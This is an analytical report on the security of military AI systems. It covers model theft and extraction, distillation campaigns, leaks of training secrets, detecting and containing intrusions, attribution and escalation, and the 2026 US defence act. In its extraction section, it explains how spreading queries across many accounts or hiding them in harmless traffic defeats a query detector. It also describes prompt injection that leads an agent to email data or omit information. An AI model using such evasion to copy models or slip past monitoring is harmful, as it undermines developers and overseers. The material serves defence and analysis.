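*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company began a limited release. The group is described as having used the model, with no mention of stolen weights or a foreign state. The breach is still a warning for armed forces, whose AI projects involve many contractors.

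The Financial Times story covered only one of the Pentagon's current main suppliers, since the Pentagon has moved nearly all its classified work away from Anthropic. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that Maven users had by then tried both ChatGPT and Grok. Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one falls behind, but it also gives spies more companies to steal from.

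### Copying a model by querying it

A spy who cannot reach the weights may be able to build an imitation by model extraction, training a new model on the original's answers. Fidelity measures how closely the copy matches the original:

fidelity = inputs on which copy and original agree ÷ all inputs tested.

Fidelity differs from accuracy because the copy gets credit for repeating the original's mistakes. Suppose the original is right on 98.4% of pictures and the copy on 97%. If they never err on the same picture, they disagree on 1.6% + 3% = 4.6%, so fidelity is 95.4%. If the copy makes all the original's mistakes and some of its own, fidelity is 98.6%. Someone who just wants a working mine detector will care about the copy's 97% accuracy. An attacker who wants to find the original's blind spots needs a copy that shares them, and a high fidelity score on ordinary pictures may be only weak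 evidence that it does.

Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether defenders would notice the queries. The researchers, from the German branch of the defence company Thales and several German universities, presented the study at a military communications conference in Bath. Their target was a small model that reads handwritten digits with 98.4% accuracy. The simulated attacker had 2,500 queries, which it produced by altering pictures step by step with a variant of the fast gradient sign method.

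The defence was PRADA, a well-known detector from 2018. It measures the distances between a user's successive queries, which normally follow a bell curve, and raises an alarm when their distribution differs too much from that curve. In this test, it needed at least 50 queries from a user before it could make that comparison.

The researchers ran four versions of the attack. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attack queries that the detector caught. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

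| Attack and defence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account, each user monitored separately | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 accounts taking turns, each user monitored separately | No correct alarms | 0% | 0% |
| 400 accounts, all queries monitored together | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| 400 accounts, all queries monitored together, 99% of traffic harmless | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

Spreading the attack over 400 accounts defeated the detector completely, because each account sent only six or seven queries, short of the detector's minimum of 50. Using 52 accounts would have been enough to keep each one below 50. The same method would get around the limit on queries from one set of credentials that RAND includes in its measures for SL3.

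Monitoring all users together worked well until the attacker hid the 2,500 attack queries among harmless ones. The detector then flagged nearly everything. Only 1% of the traffic belonged to the attack and only 1% of the alarms were correct, so an alarm was no more informative than picking a query at random. But to hide the attack this way, the attacker had to send about 250,000 queries in total.

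Whether that is practical depends on the network. GenAI.mil had more than two million users in one week, so 400 stolen accounts would be 0.02% of them, and a quarter of a million extra queries might pass unnoticed. A brigade with 60 users on an isolated network would be much harder to attack in this way.

Schwarzer and colleagues showed that simple disguises can get past one kind of detector. They did not report how closely the copies matched the original, and a digit reader with ten possible answers is far simpler than a model that finds vehicles in drone video. They suggest judging queries by their content instead of their statistical pattern, based on how much each query reveals when combined with all users' earlier queries, but they have not yet tested this.

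Commercial laboratories report much larger campaigns. They call the practice distillation, the technique some TrojAI teams used to make student models, but here the developer has not agreed to it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One network disguised its queries by mixing them with unrelated customers' requests, much as in the Thales study.

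By October the company had found ways to make the copying less productive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that the new methods cut the data collected by 90–99%. They restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer, which are especially useful for training another model. They also make it harder to use networks of relay servers, and Anthropic has blocked tens of thousands of accounts, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic a introdus noi măsuri împotriva copierii modelelor IA*. The company says its false alarm rate is below 0.1%. All these figures come from Anthropic, which can only estimate what undetected copiers still collect.

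Anthropic accused Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber skills of leading American models. This accusation is the clearest link to military matters because the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI. Zhipu said the listing had no factual basis.

A distilled model can be useful without closely matching the original. Someone who wants a copy that can find software flaws does not care whether it answers other questions as Claude would.

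### Secrets in the weights

A language model can reveal its training data. It is trained to predict the next token, and because general knowledge doesn't help it predict a telephone number or an informant's name, it can only do so by storing the detail in its weights. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of this data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some included people's names and contact details, and some had appeared in only one training document.

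However, recovery is unreliable, as the search for the Harry Potter backdoor in unprompted text showed. A spy who already knows part of a secret report is more likely to recover the rest, because the opening words may prompt the model to continue it.

This matters more now that the Pentagon wants companies to train models on classified data. MIT Technology Review reported the plan in 2026, citing a US defence official, and The Decoder summarised it in *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, language models on classified networks could read secret files to answer a question but did not learn from them. Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI or xAI would make special military versions of their models by training copies of them on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see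 it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

The arrangement deals sensibly with spies inside the companies but does less about the model's future users. Someone with a clearance still needs a reason to see each secret, and access controls on files enforce this. But if the training data includes reports that name an informant at a foreign port, a supply officer who has never been allowed to read those reports could ask the model whom to contact there and get the informant's name. The officer would have broken no rule, and the file system would not block or record the disclosure because the officer opened no file.

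Developers can train the model to refuse such questions, but persistent users get past refusals. Separate models would be safer. With ten compartments of secret information, ten models could each learn from one. An analyst cleared for three of them could then use three models, but none could connect facts across compartments, and making such connections is much of the reason for training on intelligence in the first place. A model for every possible combination would mean

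2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 models.

Training a model on battlefield assessments also makes the theft of its weights more serious, because the weights then hold some unknown part of those assessments, while an ordinary commercial model holds no military secrets. If an informant's name later becomes too dangerous to keep, technicians can delete a report that contains it within seconds, but the only dependable way to remove the name from the weights is to retrain the model without it.

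The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to find out how well the models perform. That would also be a good time to test for leaks. Testers could plant invented secrets in the images' captions and measure how often users could extract them.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves open

Retrieval avoids much of this problem because the secrets stay in documents. A well-designed system first checks which files a user may see, searches only those, and gives the model the passages it finds. The supply officer's question about the port would then return nothing from the informant reports. If the system instead checks permissions only after the model has written its answer, the answer may already contain the secret in different words.

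Retrieval also lets administrators withdraw a document and have it disappear from later answers, and they can record which passages the model received.

It cannot correct a wrong label. If a clerk files the informant report under general port information, the system will show it to anyone with an interest in ports. It also does not stop a user from deducing a secret, such as a list of struggling units, from individually harmless documents, or prevent an injection like EchoLeak from using the victim's permissions.

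Someone who steals the search index can recover secret text from it. Many systems index documents by turning each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that they can find text with a similar meaning. In 2023 Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. An armed force therefore has to protect the index as strictly as the documents.

Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes the choice of how much data to give an AI tool as a Catch-22, according to The News International. Too much data creates a security risk, and too little makes the tool less useful. With retrieval, someone still has to decide how much data to provide, but can do so separately for each user.

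### The record of what analysts asked

The questions staff ask an AI model can be as revealing as its answers. If staff who plan amphibious operations spend a week asking about the tides, cranes and road bridges at one port, a spy who reads their questions can guess the plan without seeing any secret documents. The more staff use the model, the more a spy can read. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, so their chat histories may hold early drafts of everything the office produces.

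Who keeps the record of what users type depends on how the armed force obtained the model. Anthropic could not see what Pentagon users typed into the delivered version of Claude. A hosted model may leave copies with the supplier or a cloud company. Staff who choose to use a commercial chatbot at home create another record, outside any military control. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but did not say what kind of work it was.

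Deleting all records would hide the questions, but it would also leave investigators as blind as they were with the first NGC2 prototype. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text briefly, store it apart from the model, and let only a few investigators read it.

Encryption protects questions as they travel, but perhaps not forever. ProtoThema describes a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", in which intelligence services store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it one day. Concern grew in December 2026, when the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies threatened some existing encryption, though American officials considered the risk neither immediate nor widespread. Weights stolen in encrypted form would probably be obsolete by the time anyone could decrypt them, but an informant's name could still get someone killed ten years later.

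### Espionage that is proven, alleged or feared

No public evidence proves that a state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably two, of such weights leaking permanently. These were Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023, and the Mistral model. Neither leak is known to have been an act of espionage.

American courts have established thefts of other material. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. In 2025 Thiergart had put the number of documents involved at more than 500 and called the chip designs classified, but they were commercial secrets. A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the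 government asked for it.

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with two people in China to steal data on military aircraft from Boeing and other American contractors. His is the best-known conviction involving defence suppliers, though it had nothing to do with AI.

In other cases, the state's role in a confirmed theft is uncertain. Operation Aurora, which became public in 2010, began with deceptive messages to selected employees and compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies. Google traced the attack to China. Chinese officials called the suggestion that their government had taken part groundless, and Beijing has continued to deny state hacking and say it opposes all cyberattacks. The distillation campaigns are also allegations. Anthropic accuses companies, which would have reason enough to copy a competitor's product without a government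 order.

Much of the public debate concerns unproven attacks. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, considers it very likely that Chinese intelligence is targeting American AI laboratories, citing a long record of Chinese attempts to steal technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was sure in 2025 that people were trying to steal "algorithmic secrets", some of them worth $100 million and only a few lines long, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He was asking for government help at the time, and his company competes with Chinese ones. But a later RAND study supports his concern about such secrets. It found them harder to protect than model weights because they are spread across code, documents and conversations, and can leak from a visible screen.

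These fears are plausible, and the lack of confirmed cases does little to weaken them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The United States also keeps its own operations secret. RAND cites documents, published by the Washington Post in 2013, showing that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

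## Detecting an intrusion, containing it and working out who did it

A spy or saboteur usually wants a military model to keep running after the intrusion. Copying the weights does not change the model's answers, and a backdoor changes them only when its trigger appears. Staff still see software that starts on time, responds at its usual speed and gives mostly correct answers.

### Why a compromised model looks healthy

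Ordinary security tools search for known malicious code, unfamiliar programs and connections to suspicious addresses. A poisoned model may involve none of these. Its file still contains only weights, and an approved program loads it in the usual way. *Defending AI Systems*, from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project that writes security guidance, notes that attackers can compromise an AI system without touching the servers and networks it runs on.

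The model's errors are also poor evidence, because a healthy model makes them too. Suppose a drone's recognition model normally misses 8% of vehicles and an attack raises this to 10%. Statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. To reach that, analysts would have to check

n = 4 × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 740 vehicles.

To check each of the model's identifications, analysts have to establish what was really there, and in a war few people can go and look. Even if the checks showed that the model had got worse, the cause could be new terrain or bad weather rather than an intrusion.

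Microsoft says faults are also harder to investigate in language models than in ordinary software, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. With ordinary software, engineers repeat the input that caused a fault and trace the fault to a line of code. An officer who reports one strange answer from a language model may be unable to reproduce it, and the help desk will probably close the case.

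On a military network, an AI security incident should include an attack on an AI system by ordinary means. For example, an intruder might steal an administrator's password and replace a model's weights, and login records may be the best evidence of this. The definition used by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is too narrow for this purpose because it covers only attacks that use AI-specific methods that traditional security systems cannot identify. New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC (2024), warned in guidance issued with its allies that advanced attackers often combine several methods.

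### The signals a defender can watch

The simplest check for tampering with a model is to hash its weights file. A monitoring program can recalculate the hash every hour and compare it with the hash of the version reviewers approved and signed. As with training data, this reveals only changes made after approval, so it misses a backdoor that was already there. It also misses an intruder who leaves the file alone and alters the pictures going into the model or the labels coming out.

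Defenders can also compare a new model file's cryptographic hash with those of known malicious files, but an attacker can change the hash completely by changing one byte. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar codes. The defender counts the positions in which two codes differ. Two unrelated 256-bit codes would differ in about 128 positions, so a difference of only nine suggests that one file is a modified copy of the other. But many legitimate models descend from the same public original, so similarity alone is weak evidence that a model is malicious. Researchers have also documented few malicious model files for defenders to compare against.

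Records of inputs and outputs can reveal changes that a file check cannot. If a mine-hunting model normally marks 3% of shapes as mines and one week marks only 1%, the model, the sonar, the seabed or the enemy's tactics have changed. Comparing rates catches large shifts but misses small ones. An attack that made the model miss ten mines among 20,000 shapes would lower the rate only from 3% to 2.95%.

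The model's confidence in its answers is harder to interpret. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) points out that very low confidence can indicate a manipulated input, but so can unusually high confidence, because a successful evasion attack may cause the model to assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

Test cases with known answers are more sensitive, at least for recognition models, which normally give the same picture the same label every time. Imagine that technicians run 200 fixed pictures through the model each morning, and that tampering has changed its answer on 1% of all pictures. The chance that at least one test picture exposes the change is

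1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Technicians can check an image recognition model for tampering by running it on the same 200 test pictures every morning and comparing its labels with earlier ones. One changed label is enough to justify an investigation. The test can't detect tampering that affects only tanks with orange roof panels, however, if none of the pictures contains such a tank. An intruder who finds the pictures can also make sure that the model still labels them correctly, so technicians should store them away from the network they are checking. Language models need several runs per question because their answers vary even without tampering.

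Query records are better for detecting theft than sabotage. If an account suddenly sends ten times its usual amount of text, someone may be using it to copy or overload the model, and slower responses suggest an attempt to overload it. Schwarzer and colleagues showed that a thief can easily avoid this kind of monitoring by spreading queries over hundreds of accounts. A spy who asks three well-chosen questions a day through a stolen account will look like an ordinary user.

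The most useful record of an agent's activity is its list of tool calls, together with the documents it had just read. In the example of the logistics officer and the false supplier, the log would show that the agent retrieved the supplier's notice, looked up stocks the officer had not asked about and wrote to the supplier, all in one session. A rule against sending data to the author of a document the agent has just read could have raised an alarm. The log would look normal if the planted text had only made the agent leave a late delivery out of its answer, because an omission requires no tool call.

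People cannot read all these records, so the Coalition for Secure AI suggests having language models search them for suspicious exchanges. The searching model also reads any instructions an attacker planted in those exchanges. The Coalition warns that attackers can target AI-based investigation tools and suggests running them in isolation. Investigators also need a session number on every record so that they can follow a request from the question to the retrieved documents to the answer. The logs should be kept on a separate machine, where an intruder who controls the model's server cannot edit them. The first NGC2 prototype kept no such logs, so investigators could not have searched for suspicious exchanges or traced requests in this way.

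### From isolation to replacement

Suppose technicians at a division headquarters discover that someone replaced the weights of their vehicle-recognition model within the past eight days.

Responders first have to cut the model off from the systems that use its answers, especially those that build target lists. Someone needs the authority to do this immediately. In the framework's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and they consult lawyers. A headquarters in combat may not have time to consult lawyers, and its commander has to weigh the danger of wrong labels against the loss of the model's help.

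The framework recommends different restrictions for different kinds of language-model system:

| What the system does | What to restrict first |
|---|---|
| Only answers questions | Filter its inputs and outputs |
| Remembers earlier conversations | Separate users' sessions and clear the memory |
| Retrieves documents | Quarantine the suspect source and check what the search returns |
| Acts through tools | Disable the tools and tighten permissions |

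As a milder option for agents, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests allowing only read-only tools and requiring approval for high-impact actions.

Clearing a memory also destroys the planted text that investigators need. The framework therefore calls for forensic copies before containment, whereas the Isle of Man centre puts stopping the harm first and wants containment to be reversible. Disconnecting the server from the network but leaving it switched on mostly satisfies both. Copying a two-terabyte model over an office connection would take more than four hours, which is too long to leave a corrupted model connected to a targeting system.

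Next, administrators cancel the passwords, keys and access tokens that the model and its connected programs used, because an intruder who has copied them could otherwise return through another server. If the intruder had an administrator's password, the team also has to look for new accounts the intruder may have created.

The division then needs a working replacement. Reloading an earlier version takes minutes if someone has kept a verified copy offline. Cisco, which sells AI security products, recommends keeping earlier versions for this purpose. But an earlier version also has flaws that retraining had since fixed, including any weaknesses the enemy had learned to exploit. It may also contain the same backdoor if the intruder arrived earlier than the technicians think. In a system that developers retrain weekly, an intruder who stayed for nine months could have tampered with about 39 versions.

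While the older version runs, analysts trace which decisions the suspect version influenced. Suppose it processed 40,000 images in those eight days and marked 1,200 vehicles as hostile, of which 90 entered target lists. Checking those 90 by hand at ten minutes each takes 15 hours, and analysts start with the targets that have not yet been struck.

This would not reveal enemy tanks that the model had labelled as trucks. To find those, the analysts can run all 40,000 images through the clean version and examine every disagreement. This takes about 67 minutes at ten images a second, but it is possible only if the division kept the images. With a language model, they also need the original answers, because running the same prompts again may produce different ones. Answers are hardest to trace when staff have copied them into other documents, as they did with the chatbot's report on the Chinese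 ship.

### Why retraining is slower than patching

A programmer can patch the faulty lines of ordinary software, but a model's bad answer comes from weights that many examples shaped together, so nobody can confidently edit just the faulty part. Developers first have to find the corrupted data, which may mean checking months of recordings from several suppliers. Cisco recommends recording which models were trained on which data, so that developers know where to start looking. They then retrain the model, test it on data from a separate source, convert it for the equipment it runs on, get it approved by reviewers, and transfer it across any air gap.

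They also have to search the model's own output. If a corrupted model labelled last month's pictures and developers added them to the training data, deleting the enemy's original 300 pictures could leave thousands of false labels behind.

Project AMMO's suppliers advertise updates within days, but these are for a small model with a working pipeline. A repair would be that fast only if developers already knew which data to remove. An armed force usually cannot retrain a commercial language model from scratch, because the supplier holds the training data. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the supplier responsible for the model's soundness and the customer responsible for filtering inputs and detecting incidents. A military customer can therefore discover that a model is corrupted but have to wait for the supplier to repair it.

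In the meantime, units have to work without the system. If 20 people using Maven really match a staff of 2,000, the same 20 would manage about 1% of that work with the system switched off. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand which tasks to keep doing by hand, perhaps tracking friendly units and no-strike zones, and which to drop.

Axios reported that some soldiers at Fort Irwin temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 in July 2026 because of connection problems. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. As they gain confidence with the tablets, they may stop using the whiteboards unless they are ordered to keep practising with them. The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO rehearse its secondary systems instead of making a digital copy of every existing procedure, and warns that people lose skills they delegate to machines.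 Saltini likewise argues that armed forces need to be able to return to manual control when a system behaves oddly.

### Nine months in a National Guard network

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had access to one American state's Army National Guard network from March to December 2024. The group "extensively compromised" the network, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo based on Pentagon findings and quoted by Defense One (2025). The group collected the network's configuration and its traffic with Guard networks in every other state and at least four territories, including administrators' credentials and network diagrams. SecureWorld's *Salt Typhoon Breached U.S. Army National Guard, DHS Memo Reveals* (2025) adds that the group stole service members' personal information and went undetected throughout the nine months.

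The published accounts concern an ordinary network, where the usual signs of an intrusion were at least there to find. Corrupted weights would leave fewer signs. The length of the intruder's stay also affects how long to keep logs. An organisation that deletes them after 90 days would have lost the record of a March break-in by the end of June, so an investigator in December could not have established which models or files the intruder reached first.

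The traffic between states also matters for containment, because if the stolen credentials worked on other Guard networks, changing the passwords in one state would have left the rest exposed. A military AI system that shares data with allied or neighbouring commands has the same problem, and its operators need to know in advance whom to warn.

### Exercises and allied work

Army Cyber Command has begun looking for such weaknesses while systems are still in development. Eubank told Axios that his command had assessed NGC2's cyber defences alongside its trials over the past year and fed the findings directly into the design. His statement does not include the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessors tried to corrupt a model or only to break into the network around it.

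In April 2026 the Army also brought 14 executives from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The scenario was a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapt faster than human defenders could respond. Participants looked for existing AI tools that could help and ways to overcome the weaknesses of old and mismatched networks. Eubank left with 19 points for reflection and improvement, none of them a specific product. The Army hopes to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

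The exercise considered how an enemy might attack with AI and how the Army could use AI to defend itself. The Army's announcement mentions no attack on the Army's own AI models, though each AI agent it adds for defense is another system it must protect. Participants only talked through the problem, so nobody had to decide under pressure whether to switch off a system that troops were using. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding such a discussion every quarter, whereas the Army had held its previous exercise in the series seven months earlier. The coalition also recommends practical drills in which teams respond to poisoned data or model theft and time their response.

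Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* describes an effort by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to give organisations a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. This could help allies, since one country may record as a sensor fault what another would call evasion. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* cautions that many published defences may be imperfect or untested. In *Securing the age of AI*, Powell interviews an NCSC technical director named only as Kate and reports that systems cannot be tested against every eventuality. Some attacks will therefore get past testing, which makes detection and recovery more important.

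The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO run data-poisoning drills with industry and use defences that constantly look for deception and diagnose malfunctions. It also notes that NATO depends on its members for some kinds of cyber operation, so the alliance's response to an attack may have to wait for decisions in national capitals.

### Confirmed intrusions into military AI

Public accounts confirm intrusions into military networks but do not establish whether anyone has corrupted or stolen a model in military use. Salt Typhoon reportedly stole network and personal data. An error led to the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, and nobody has shown that an intruder used the flaws in NGC2. Saltini wrote in 2024 that adversaries "likely already are" working to exploit weaknesses in military AI, but based this on the general record of Russian and Chinese hacking and cited no specific case.

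Neither of two AI incident collections cited by Krawczyk and colleagues counts intrusions into military systems. They report that the AI Incident Database, which is public, held 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026, including accidents and wrongful arrests as well as attacks. The other collection lists 500 attacks on AI, more than half of them aimed at the model itself. Krawczyk and colleagues also caution that many attacks go unreported.

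Before an intrusion into military AI can become public, the victims have to notice it, recognise that the AI was affected, and either disclose it or let it leak. If they notice half of all intrusions, recognise half of those correctly, and a fifth of the recognised cases become public, then the share that becomes public is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05.

At that rate, ten intrusions would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of leaving no public trace. The rates are invented, but none is obviously too low. The public learned of the National Guard intrusion about seven months after it ended, and only because the transparency group Property of the People obtained the internal memo and shared it with NBC News, according to CPO Magazine. Scripps News' *Salt Typhoon hack targeted National Guard computer networks, DHS memo says* reported that authorities had not disclosed which state was affected.

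### Telling an attack from a fault

Even a government that knows everything about a malfunction in its own AI system may not know whether anyone caused it. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, which summarises RAND Europe's September 2026 study, attributes part of this ambiguity to the fragility of the models, which often fail without being attacked.

Investigators can reason about it with odds. Suppose 1 in 100 serious malfunctions is an attack, so the odds start at 1 to 99. The investigators find that the errors are concentrated on one type of enemy tank, a pattern they judge to be 20 times as likely after an attack as in an ordinary fault. The odds rise to 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%. They then discover that the weights changed outside any approved update, which they judge to be 50 times as likely after an attack. If the two findings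 are independent, the odds become

(1 × 20 × 50) to 99 = 1,000 to 99,

or about 91%. The suspicious pattern alone leaves a fault more likely, and the file record changes the conclusion. Evasion and false reports leave the weights untouched, so in those cases investigators may get no further than 17%.

The governments involved may not want the truth to come out. According to RAND Europe, the mere perception that Britain's AI systems are vulnerable weakens the credibility of its defence with adversaries and allies, so a victim has a reason to call an attack a technical fault. The attacker may do the same, and the Atlantic Council expects attackers to excuse AI-enabled attacks as an "accident" or "loss of control". A commander whose unit has made a terrible mistake may instead be tempted to blame a foreign hacker.

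### Spies, saboteurs and their governments

After confirming an intrusion, investigators still have to work out its purpose. A spy could use the network diagrams that Salt Typhoon took to find valuable files, but a saboteur could use them to choose which server to disable. Homeland Security warned in its memo that the group could use the stolen material to break into other Guard units. According to CPO Magazine, the group appears to have shifted its focus from simple espionage to gaining lasting footholds in defence and infrastructure systems. Such footholds are also useful for long-term spying, so they are only moderate evidence of planned sabotage.

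An intruder's purpose is easier to infer from changes to a system than from theft. An intruder who has altered training data, or installed a program that waits for a command, is probably preparing to do damage. Someone who copies a model may want its capability or may want to practise evasion attacks on it, and the entry in the server's log would be the same in either case.

To identify the government responsible, investigators typically compare the intruder's servers, code, working hours and choice of victims with earlier cases. They can recognise Salt Typhoon partly because it also broke into many telecommunications companies. Attacks on AI may leave much less evidence to compare. A printed patch can't be traced to a server, and anyone can post poisoned text under a false name. A new malicious model may not resemble any earlier case, because so few have been documented. States can also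 imitate each other's methods.

RAND Europe adds that techniques for attacking AI are spreading to groups outside government, so a skilled attack is no longer clear evidence that a state was responsible. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a companion study of command and control, notes that civilian companies own much of the computing and communications infrastructure that armed forces now use. Investigators may therefore need a company's records before they can tell a minister who was responsible.

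### Credibility, trust and escalation

Experts discussed these dangers well before today's language models. RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear war in May and June 2017. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) described one scenario from the workshops, in which commanders launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone has fed wrong information. The resulting RAND paper reported that many experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

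RAND's studies for the British government concern strategic stability, a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. Attacks on AI could upset it. If a state's enemies think they can blind its targeting software, they may expect to win a war they would otherwise avoid. Allies may hesitate to share data with a force whose systems they distrust. A state unsure how long its own systems will stay reliable may strike early, while it still trusts them.

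The gravest risk described in the RAND Europe study comes from systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might corrupt a model's satellite data only to stop it from tracking tanks. If the same link carries warnings of missile launches, the victim could lose those too and conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Saltini describes a similar danger, in which compromised surveillance software feeds false information into nuclear decisions. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, adds that AI outside nuclear systems can leave less time for decisions, and that a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can inspect may push a leader towards acting.

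The Atlantic Council is less alarmed and sees nothing fundamentally new in AI's vulnerabilities. It argues that states respond to an attack's target, physical damage and casualties, regardless of the technology used. At its workshop in Washington, experts discussed how to respond to a hypothetical mass drone attack on the Baltic region. They mostly preferred to start with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and they rejected using a nuclear weapon over NATO territory to disable the drones' electronics.

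This supports the view that using AI in an attack does not itself provoke a more extreme response, but the participants knew they were under attack. The scenario left out the situation that worries RAND Europe, in which a trusted system gives a wrong answer and nobody knows why. The Atlantic Council accepts that danger elsewhere in its study, warning that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation. The two organizations therefore disagree less about the risk than about whether to call it new. Deception is not new, but one corrupted system can now mislead many commands at once, with less time to check.

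Publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of the strategic effects that people expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes this mainly to a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to ease. If he is right, the limited effects of the past thirty years are only weak evidence that operations in the next few years will be similarly limited.

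The studies differ more on what governments should tell their rivals. RAND Europe recommends clear red lines, channels of communication with adversaries, reviews after serious incidents and more information sharing among allies. The Atlantic Council wants NATO members to agree on thresholds among themselves, including whether poisoning an enemy's data counts as an offensive cyber operation, but to keep the precise thresholds and responses secret. Secrecy may deter a deliberate attacker, who has to allow for the harshest response, but it doesn't help two governments facing a malfunction that neither caused. They would need a channel for asking about it and logs good enough to make a denial believable.

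## Security rules, contract terms and reporting duties

Investigators can only use logs that someone kept, and a supplier might not tell its military customer about a theft unless a law or contract requires it. In the United States, Congress sets many of these duties in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law it passes each year. The act for 2026, in force since 18 December 2025, is the first to order a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026).

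### What the 2026 act requires

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a single policy for the cybersecurity of all its AI. The policy must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and require training for staff to recognise weaknesses specific to AI. The Pentagon also had to review its existing practices and report the gaps to the armed services committees by 31 August.

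U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework and add it to its contract rules. Any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon would have to comply. The framework covers training data, source code and weights as well as the finished product. Its strictest requirements apply to the models that the most capable attackers want, and must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which include classified networks.

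Those requirements could help protect the supplier's own copy of a model, which is outside the military network. But they would be hard to meet, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly fall well short of the security needed to stop a determined state.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The agency must identify which parts of the supply chain would help an adversary most. Companies do not have to follow the guidance.

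| Weakness | Where the act covers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in model files, altered weights | Sections 1512 and 1513 | How to find a backdoor in a model on delivery |
| Data poisoning | Section 1513 | How to vet the public text that commercial models learn from |
| Prompt injection, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own safeguards) | Section 1512 | What attack success rate is acceptable |
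| Model extraction and theft of weights | Sections 1512, 1513 and 6601 | Models captured along with a drone or vehicle |
| Insiders | Section 1513 | How strictly suppliers must vet staff |
| Evasion and false reports | Not named | Printed patches, decoys and forged evidence |

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning among the risks in section 1512, but the enacted text names it only in section 1513. The difference matters because section 1513 sets no deadline for its framework. The Pentagon may still include data poisoning in its section 1512 policy, since that section's list of threats is not exhaustive.

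Rules of this kind are poorly suited to evasion, because an auditor can find no fault with a supplier's network even if its model fails to detect a tank under a printed patch. A separate framework for assessing AI models may be a better place to address it. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the framework is due by June 2027 and must set standards for performance and testing as well as security.

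The act also bans AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, although the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterintelligence. The secretary must give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams. The act also requires the Pentagon to categorise its "technical debt", the future work created by expedient choices in software, which could reveal the kind of postponed maintenance that General Stanton complained about.

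### Deadlines and published results

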